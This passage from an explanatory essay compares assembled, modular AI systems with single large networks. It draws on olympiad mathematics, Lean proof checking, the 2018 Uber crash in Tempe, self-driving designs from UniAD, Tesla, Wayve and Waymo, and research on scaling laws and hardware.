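| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 5 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Not officially entered |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 256,000 tokens of output | Three AI models, then human experts |

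The South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold* described both 2025 models as general-purpose, though Gemini had some specialized preparation. Google DeepMind gave it extra training on theorem proving and other multi-step problems, a selection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and general hints on tackling olympiad questions. Gemini could also explore several possible solutions in parallel and combine them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model had no tools or internet access. OpenAI also said that it had not built the model specifically for the olympiad.

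The test conditions also differed somewhat from the contestants'. A mathematics professor called the test "a computerized approximation of the exam" in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google officially entered. The olympiad's coordinators confirmed that Gemini's answers were complete and correct, but they did not examine the model or how Google had run it.

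In 2026, several systems solved all six olympiad problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 42 out of 42, without tools or agent software. The model wrote four separate solutions to each problem. Three AI models checked all 24 against marking guides and accepted them. Human experts then gave full marks to the one solution per problem that Anthropic had chosen in advance. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also reported full marks. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

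These results show that a model can reach the top of the olympiad without a symbolic engine. We can't tell from them how much the engines helped or hindered in 2024, because the problems, the underlying language models and their training had all changed. AlphaProof also already had a pretrained language model at its centre.

Systems that write formal proofs also improved quickly. In December 2025, AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, took the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for university students. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver proved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. People no longer have to translate problems into Lean for such a system. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language and it writes the Lean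 version itself.

AxiomProver also did without AlphaGeometry's special engine. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Zhao (2026) quotes Axiom's commentary on a problem about the centres of circles, under a heading that describes a geometry engine as "Not A Must-Have". Formal proof therefore remained competitive at this level but no longer needed the hand-built geometry module or the human translators.

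### Lean as a checker

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to verify, as Wilkins (2025) pointed out in *AIs score top marks in mathematics* after the 2025 results. Somebody has to read them, and a fluent proof can hide a false step. Anthropic's three AI judges had marking guides that the company had checked against published solutions, and human experts could check six proofs in a reasonable time. A new research result has no published solution to check against, and its proof may be far longer.

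Lean can do this job without helping to find the proof. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a *type*, a precise description of what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object that fits that description. A small program called the kernel, which has no learned weights, checks the fit by applying fixed logical rules. If a single step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it looks.

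The checker is therefore a different kind of module from AlphaGeometry's engine, which derived part of the proof. When a problem could not be expressed in the engine's language, the whole system failed. A checker only tests the result, so the network that produces the proof can change completely without any change to the checker. Aristo's combining program neither derived answers nor checked whether they were true. It estimated how far to trust each solver.

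The two roles can overlap. AlphaProof searched for its steps in Lean and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, so Lean guided both search and training. But a learned model still proposed the steps. Lean's website describes a similar division of labour in Tau Ceti, a project to build a library of formal mathematics. People set the direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

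Two results from 2026 show how far this arrangement can go. In September, Anthropic published a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in Lean. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' main task was to put known mathematics into a form that a computer could check. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted entirely of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that a four-page note accompanied it, but no ordinary paper.

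Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which the proof depends. The certification had four parts:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis to make sure it meant what mathematicians mean by it.
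2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, including Lean's official kernel and others in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It covered all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, checked almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. Claude Code, an AI tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof, ran these checks. Its involvement matters less than it would if an AI had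 judged the proof, because the kernels determined the results and anyone can rerun the checks with the published scripts.

The first item on the communities' list still required human judgement. A kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what people wanted to know. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to examine only a short statement and its definitions, however long the proof was. This is partly why checkable outputs are appealing as a way to supervise AI. But most questions have no formal statement. No kernel can confirm that particles in melting iron move faster, because that depends on facts about iron as well as on logic.

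A successful check also does not explain the proof. Rubinstein has been using Claude and two other AI systems to write a version that mathematicians can study. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler statements. It did not fully prove any of them and still relied on the Lean code for those.

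## Self-driving cars: separate stages in a safety-critical system

Driving has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, because nobody has written a formal statement of safe driving that a program could check a route against. A car also has to act within a fraction of a second. In the 2010s, most developers divided driving into stages that engineers could build and test separately. Both these cars and cars built around a single network have driven on public roads, and a government investigation reconstructed one fatal failure almost moment by moment.

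### One pedestrian, six stages

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing 60 metres ahead of the car. In a typical design of the period, the information passes through six stages:

1. Sensing produces camera images, radar signals and lidar points. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The car also compares what it senses with a detailed map to work out its own position.
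2. Detection turns these data into a list of objects. The pedestrian becomes a box with a position, a size and the label "pedestrian".
3. Tracking links the boxes from successive moments. If this box has moved 0.7 metres in half a second, the tracker adds a speed of 1.4 metres per second and a direction across the road.
4. Prediction uses the label and the track to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. It passes on one or more possible paths.
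5. Planning chooses a route and speed that keep clear of those paths. Here, the car should stop before the crossing.
6. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Each stage receives only a summary of the earlier stages' work. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that programmers of early systems chose which facts to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. As with the cup robot's object list, later stages cannot use anything left out of this record, such as a pedestrian's glance over their shoulder.

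### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's recorded data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a modified Volvo with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software was driving the car at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

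The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The table shows how it handled the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
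| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The prediction stage used an object's past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, the software used the label's goal, which for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane. It did not predict in either case that she would cross the road.

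Even if the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because its designers had not made crossing a possible goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Yet Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

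At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner found a way around the supposedly stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, that route was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay out of concern that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to step in. The car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make one less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

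The delay made matters worse, but the prediction errors had already used up most of the available time. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took

7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds

which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. Braking at once would have cut the speed by only about 8 mph. At 2.5 seconds, by contrast, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact, and within the same limits it needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at that moment would have been just early enough, assuming that the brakes responded immediately.

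The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

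The NTSB's official probable cause was instead the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

### What the stages recorded and what they lost

The separate stages made this reconstruction possible. Investigators could match each change of label to the prediction that followed, and Uber could change the rules responsible. Its later software kept an object's history when the label changed and accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also removed the one-second delay, permitted hard braking to make a collision less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. When the company simulated the crash with newer software, the car identified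 the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, investigators depended on Uber to play back the data, and a record of labels shows when a classification changed but doesn't explain why it changed.

The same record shows how a failure can arise between stages. The radar detected the woman from about 107 metres away, and the sensors kept tracking her until the crash. Her changing position would have shown that she was crossing, but the rule about labels kept that information from the prediction stage. A detector that sometimes switches labels and a predictor tested on steady labels might each pass their own tests, yet be dangerous when combined.

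The crash does not mean that separate stages were bound to fail. Uber kept the stages separate and fixed the fault by passing more information between them. A single network might also have missed the woman if its training data contained few people crossing outside crosswalks.

### UniAD trains the stages together

Some researchers had already built driving systems without these boundaries. In 1989, a small network called ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a van along a road, and in 2016 Nvidia trained a convolutional network to turn the view from a front camera into steering commands. By the early 2020s, such networks could drive in simulated towns. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) considered them too hard to interpret, and their safety too hard to guarantee, for busy city streets.

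Their own system, UniAD, keeps the stages but changes what passes between them. In place of boxes and labels, the modules exchange *queries*, lists of numbers whose content the network learns. It works as follows:

1. An encoder combines the camera images into a single description of the scene from above.
2. A tracking module gives each road user a query and updates it from frame to frame. A mapping module does the same for lanes, dividers and crossings.
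3. A motion module predicts several possible paths for all road users together, including the car itself.
4. An occupancy module divides the ground into a grid and predicts which cells will be occupied.
5. A planner combines the car's own query with a command such as "turn left" and produces a route. A hand-written calculation then shifts the route away from cells that should be occupied.

This design keeps a road user's history in its query, so a change of label would not automatically erase that history, whereas it did in Tempe.

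The researchers first trained tracking and mapping, then trained all the modules together. They trained each module to reduce its own error, but also used the planner's error to adjust the modules before it. The table shows results on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The distance is the average gap between the planned route and the human driver's route. A collision means the planned route would have hit something.

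| Version | Distance from the human's route | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network with a separate output for each task | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion prediction | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All modules | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The designed modules clearly helped, since the planner that went straight from the scene to a route had almost twice the collision rate of the full system. But part of the improvement came from the hand-written shift rather than joint training. In another experiment, adding the shift reduced the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, although it moved the route slightly further from the human driver's.

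UniAD could sometimes plan a sensible route even when its tracking module missed an object or misjudged its direction. That is useful in traffic, but it makes the intermediate results a less reliable guide to the car's behaviour. For example, the object list can't fully explain a route that avoids a pedestrian missing from the list. Subramanian and colleagues had found a similar problem with a counting module that could ignore the find module's output.

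The evidence also has a large gap. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that Hu and colleagues tested UniAD only in "open loop", comparing its plans with recordings. No car carried out the plans, so the tests could not show whether UniAD would recover from its own mistakes. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) adds that models tested on nuScenes can plan largely from the car's current speed and movement, with little use of perception. Later research has still followed UniAD's direction. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point, and *UniTeD* (2026) reports that a newer system also planned better when its developers trained perception and planning together.

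### Tesla and Wayve move towards one network

Tesla moved to an end-to-end design for a different reason. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found human values very hard to put into code. Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. A driver has to weigh the wait against the risk of crossing the centre line, and the right choice depends on visibility, oncoming traffic and how long the van is likely to stay. A hand-written planner needs a rule or a number for each of these considerations, while a network can learn the trade-off from recordings of people driving. According to Understanding AI, Tesla scrapped its old code and made the switch around 2023.

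Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, trains a single transformer-based model for the whole driving task and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities. But the company's own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system". Wayve has published few details, but it has described training an emergency reflex that can draw on additional sensors. Its car may therefore have more separate parts than the term "single model" implies.

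### Waymo keeps the objects and checks the route

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, first used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes a gradual shift to fewer, larger models. In 2024, Waymo researchers tested a nearly monolithic design called EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, which planned routes, detected objects and mapped roads directly from camera images. It handled unusual scenes well, but it was poor at judging positions and took a lot of computing power to run.

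The system Waymo has on the road is a compromise. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three parts. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects. A slower vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual situations. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this model can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate possible routes.

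The parts of Waymo's model exchange learned lists of numbers, so designers do not have to decide in advance which details matter, and training can adjust all the parts together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road in a fixed format that engineers can inspect. Levine's robot experiments had shown how much a narrow interface can reduce performance. Waymo's design avoids most of that loss by using the learned numbers for driving and the fixed format for testing, simulation and safety checks.

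Smaller versions of the model run in the cars, and a separate layer of software checks each route before the car follows it. Like Lean's kernel, this layer does not have to rely on the model that produced the result, but it can only compare a route with the car's current estimate of the scene. Waymo does not explain what the layer tests or whether it has its own perception system. If it uses the same object list as the planner, both could miss an object that is not on the list.

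Waymo's leaders say they would merge the parts if that worked better. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research there, told an interviewer that having a few large components makes development simpler, but that there was no consensus on whether there should be just one. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has more experience running driverless cars than its rivals, but it profits if regulators and the public accept that standard. It has not published the tests behind the claim.

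### What the crash figures compare

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a human driver to allow a meaningful comparison with human drivers. The company says it serves 11 US cities without safety drivers and makes more than half a million trips a week (Axios, *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026).

Some of the evidence comes from a Waymo study that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted after peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, did another study, which Benzinga reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The most recent numbers come from Waymo's safety website.

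| Source | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed Waymo study | 56.7 million | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians; 82% fewer that injured cyclists |
| Independent insurance institute | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo's website | About 271 million, to June 2026 | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries; 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated |

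All three rows show a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but they count different kinds of crash and their mileage overlaps, so they are not three separate confirmations of one result. The independent study found an exception in Austin, where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

The figure for serious injuries is based on few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies that about 58 were expected and three occurred. Two more crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%. Deaths are even rarer. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

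These studies compare Waymo with human drivers, not with Tesla or Wayve, whose cars mostly drive with a human supervisor. Wayve began supervised rides with Uber in London in September (Wayve, 2026). At about the same time, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs into service in Austin. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* describes the Tesla launch as closed to the press and public.

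A supervised car's crash rate measures the software and the human together. If the supervisor brakes before a collision, the software's mistake never appears in the crash statistics. The supervisor can also become inattentive, as in Tempe, so the rate does not show how either would perform alone. Counting interventions does not solve the problem, because a cautious supervisor takes over in situations the car might have handled. Differences in roads, weather and the definition of a crash also make it harder to compare Waymo with Tesla. Even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of their software designs, because Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, whereas Tesla relies on cameras.

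### What regulators ask for

Whether a self-driving car has a human supervisor can depend on licensing as well as technology. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Wayve's London cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law need a human driver. Britain has offered a separate permit for driverless services since May 2026, but Wayve and Uber did not use it for their launch.

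US rules were much looser at the time of the Tempe crash. Federal guidance listed 12 safety topics for developers to consider, but companies did not have to submit a report, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not approve the reports it received. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with an operator inside. After its investigation, the NTSB (2019) recommended, among other things, that NHTSA set new requirements for companies that test these cars on public roads.

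NHTSA can also act once cars are in service. In October 2025, it began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of the company's cars going around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo recalled the software that December and told the agency that it had finished on 17 November updating every affected car. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

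NHTSA wants to know whether the update worked. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency states that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after the update. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But the rule about stopped school buses is short and explicit, and the company knew which behaviour it had to correct. Inspectable objects and a separate route check evidently did not make that correction easy.

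## Why single large models won

Even Waymo, which keeps inspectable objects and a separate route check, has merged most of its specialised models into a few large ones. Researchers have offered several explanations for this trend, which are easy to confuse because they all predict that large models win. Designers of assembled systems fixed by hand the knowledge inside modules, the boundaries between modules, or both. An explanation of why hand-written rules fail may not explain why a boundary between vision and planning would fail.

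### Errors and lost information

Suppose a system has five stages, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so a system of fairly reliable parts fails almost a quarter of the time. With ten stages, it would fail 40% of the time. The drinks-serving robot had this problem, as did ViperGPT, which made a definite decision at every step of its programs.

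Both conditions matter. If all five stages fail on the same 5% of cases, the system is still right 95% of the time. If later checks repair half of each stage's errors, it is right about 88% of the time. The calculation also applies to a single network that has to get five dependent actions right in a row, so it is an argument against long unchecked chains more than against modules.

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory, implies that if a stage receives only a summary of the original data, no processing of that summary can recover what it left out. For example, if the object list omits how full the cup is, the cup robot has to go back to the image.

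The theorem also applies to the layers of a single network, each of which can lose information. Losing information is often useful, since a robot doesn't need the pattern on the wallpaper. In a hand-assembled system, the designer decides in advance which details to keep, whereas a jointly trained system learns this from the error at the final output, whose gradient passes back across the interface. If a grip fails because a position was a few millimetres out, the perception weights change to encode position more precisely. The later layers also adapt to the typical mistakes of the earlier ones.

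The robot experiments by Levine's team fit this explanation well, although most of the improvement on the cube task came from passing richer information rather than from joint training. The Tempe crash also fits, because a rule about labels discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. But MERLIN worked about as well with its policy's gradient blocked, and Aloe depended on an object module that its designers had trained separately. These cases suggest that narrow, hand-chosen formats did more harm than the boundaries between modules themselves.

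In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch on images and text, and compared two designs given the same amount of computation, a comparison researchers rarely make. In one design, a separate vision encoder processed each image before the main network received it. In the other, a single transformer received image patches and words together from the first layer. The two designs had almost the same error, and it fell at almost the same rate as computation increased. The single transformer did slightly better at small sizes, needed fewer parameters and trained faster.

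In this test, the encoder passed on learned lists of numbers, and training adjusted both sides of the boundary together. Under those conditions, the boundary did little harm but brought no benefit. More often, engineers join parts they have trained separately. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that this needs remarkably few examples, but each part has its own settings, mixture of training data and rate of improvement with size. A single network is simpler to enlarge, which may have mattered as much as any information lost between parts.

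### Text that nobody had to label

People had to write TacAir-Soar's rules and label thousands of video frames for the CLEVRER pipeline NS-DR. Self-supervised prediction has a much larger supply of examples. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 20.3 million web documents, containing about 16 billion words, that nobody had to label. To filter out poor pages, they took only those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three.

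Free data also favour a single network. The web is full of finished sentences, but it contains very few examples of what one module should pass to another, such as a correct list of objects or the program that answers a question. A designer who wants a module to do the job it is named for usually has to pay for such examples or generate them. A network that predicts the next word can learn without labels for its intermediate steps.

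Aristo supports this explanation, since one solver built on a pretrained language model nearly matched the complete system of eight solvers. The earlier Project Halo also supports it, since it failed to acquire textbook knowledge on a large scale. But modules can learn from free data as well. MERLIN's predictor, Dreamer's world model and V-JEPA 2 all learned by predicting their inputs, and each was a separate part whose job people had chosen. The cost of labels therefore explains the decline of hand-written knowledge much better than it explains the decline of boundaries between modules.

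It also fails to explain why transformers began to replace convolutional networks in computer vision, since both kinds of network were then learning from labeled images.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning.

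The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning through self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edges and cylinders.

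Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats today's computing budget as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge. But far more computation becomes available over slightly more time than a typical project takes, and complicated hand-built methods are often badly suited to using it. Adding knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but researchers have limited time and become attached to their approach. Botvinick and colleagues had made a milder argument in 2017 that allowed built-in assumptions as general as those of a convolutional layer.

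On Omniglot, built-in knowledge became less valuable as data grew. With five alphabets for training, BPL's hand-designed strokes gave it a large lead over the attention network, but with 30 the attention network was slightly ahead. Olympiad geometry also fits the theory, because later systems achieved top results without AlphaGeometry's engine. On CLEVRER, however, VRDP regained the lead from Aloe by adding a hand-written physics engine. Sutton would count this as the short-term help that knowledge always gives, which makes his theory hard to refute with recent results. His essay also covers selected, well-known successes without counting how often built-in knowledge lasted.

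### What a tenfold increase gained in 2020

A year after Sutton's essay, Kaplan and colleagues measured how much language models improved with size. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the results followed a *power law*:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and N꜀ is a constant. If a model becomes ten times larger, with enough data and training, the constant cancels out:

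L(10N) / L(N) = 10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84

Each tenfold increase therefore cuts the loss by 16%. A loss of 3.0 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. From there, one tenfold increase reduces the loss to about 2.52, equivalent to 12 tokens, and a second reduces it to 2.11, or about eight. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation, so a tenfold increase cuts the loss by 20% for data and 11% for computation.

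These gains are small for the money. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each doubling of the model or the dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent. But the gains were predictable over more than six orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. Soar's developers had no comparable way to predict the benefit of another thousand rules.

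Later work revised part of the 2020 advice. The fitted curves implied that developers with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use less than twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann concluded that model size and the amount of data should grow at roughly the same rate, and Shukor and colleagues later found a similar result for models that also take in images.

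The power law shows that transformers kept improving and that details of their shape made little difference. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. The law does not compare transformers with assembled systems.

### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Image recognition provides a more direct test of built-in assumptions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of the assumptions that convolutional layers make about images. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats them like words, and learns their spatial relationships from scratch.

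The vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images, but moved ahead when trained on 303 million. One version reached 87.8% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while a large convolutional network trained on the same images reached 87.5% and used about 15 times as much computing time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

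Three years later, Smith, Brock and colleagues objected in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that many such comparisons used weak convolutional networks and that the strongest transformers had received far more computation. They trained NFNet, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its design. Their best model scored 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 hours of chip time. They estimated that the best vision transformers needed 120,000 to 280,000 hours on the same chips to score 90.2% to 90.45%.

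With enough data, the networks no longer needed the built-in assumption, but it did them no harm. Smith and colleagues say their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result fits less well with Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress. But convolution is an unusually general assumption that holds for nearly all photographs, while a more specific rule, such as that cups stand on tables, is wrong much more often.

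### Designs that stop improving

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* that some network designs improve faster with scale than others, so scale is not all that matters. They trained more than 100 models of ten designs, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same collection of English text. The table shows how five of the designs scored on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training.

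| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer, which a program designed | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 51.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| Performer, with a cheaper form of attention | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |
| ALBERT, which reuses weights across layers | – | 62.0 | 57.2 | 54.1 | – |

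The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes and behind at all the others, so a researcher who tested only small models would have picked the wrong design. Lightweight convolutions and the Performer stopped improving as they grew, and ALBERT got worse. Tay and colleagues suggest this may be partly because their version of ALBERT shared weights unusually widely. Models with the same size label also differed in parameter count. The large ALBERT had only 34 million parameters, while the large standard transformer had 738 million.

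The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best design at every size. This is compatible with the 2020 power law because making a transformer deeper or wider matters little, while replacing its attention with a different calculation can matter a great deal. The success of large models therefore depended on a design that kept improving with scale, as well as on money and data.

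All ten designs were single networks, so the experiment did not test an assembled agent. But it is a reason to be cautious about most of the evidence from the 2010s, because researchers usually compared module networks with their rivals at one small size. Such comparisons cannot show which design would have improved faster as it grew.

### Chips, code and money

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Its main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at multiplying large matrices. Graphics processors, made for video games and films, later proved much better at it. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats.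 A year later, another team did the same with only two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

The available hardware and software once favoured symbolic AI. It dominated mainstream research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and the field's two favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were well suited to logical rules. Hooker adds that several special-purpose computers of the period, including Japan's "fifth generation" project, also favoured logic programs. Soar and its contemporaries therefore started with tools that suited them, so unsuitable hardware cannot explain all their later trouble in acquiring knowledge.

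Once neural networks became profitable, companies designed chips for them. A new chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. Module networks also suited these chips poorly. The chips are most efficient when they repeat the same calculation for many examples at once, and module networks have fewer calculations to repeat because they build a different network for each question.

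Shared code also helped, as Parisotto's team had suggested. When one group improved the transformer, thousands of others who already used it could use the improvement, whereas a better collision predictor for NS-DR helped only that system.

Spending on individual systems also became very unequal. Hooker cites an estimate that training GPT-3 alone cost more than $12 million. Two years earlier, Ha and Schmidhuber's whole agent, with separate vision, memory and control parts, had fewer than 5 million parameters. Large investments now also go to world models, which were one part of the modular designs. AMI Labs and World Labs have recently raised about $1 billion each to develop them. But investment is partly a response to good results as well as a cause of them, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded with different hardware.

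Benchmarks both hurt and helped module networks. Most benchmarks count only final answers, so they gave designers little reason to make modules faithful. In the study by Subramanian's group, the most accurate module network was also the least faithful. But CLEVR and CLEVRER used questions generated by programs, and designers of module networks could copy the structure of those programs. General networks caught up even on these tests, which a bias in benchmarks toward general networks cannot explain.

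### Specialisation that nobody designed

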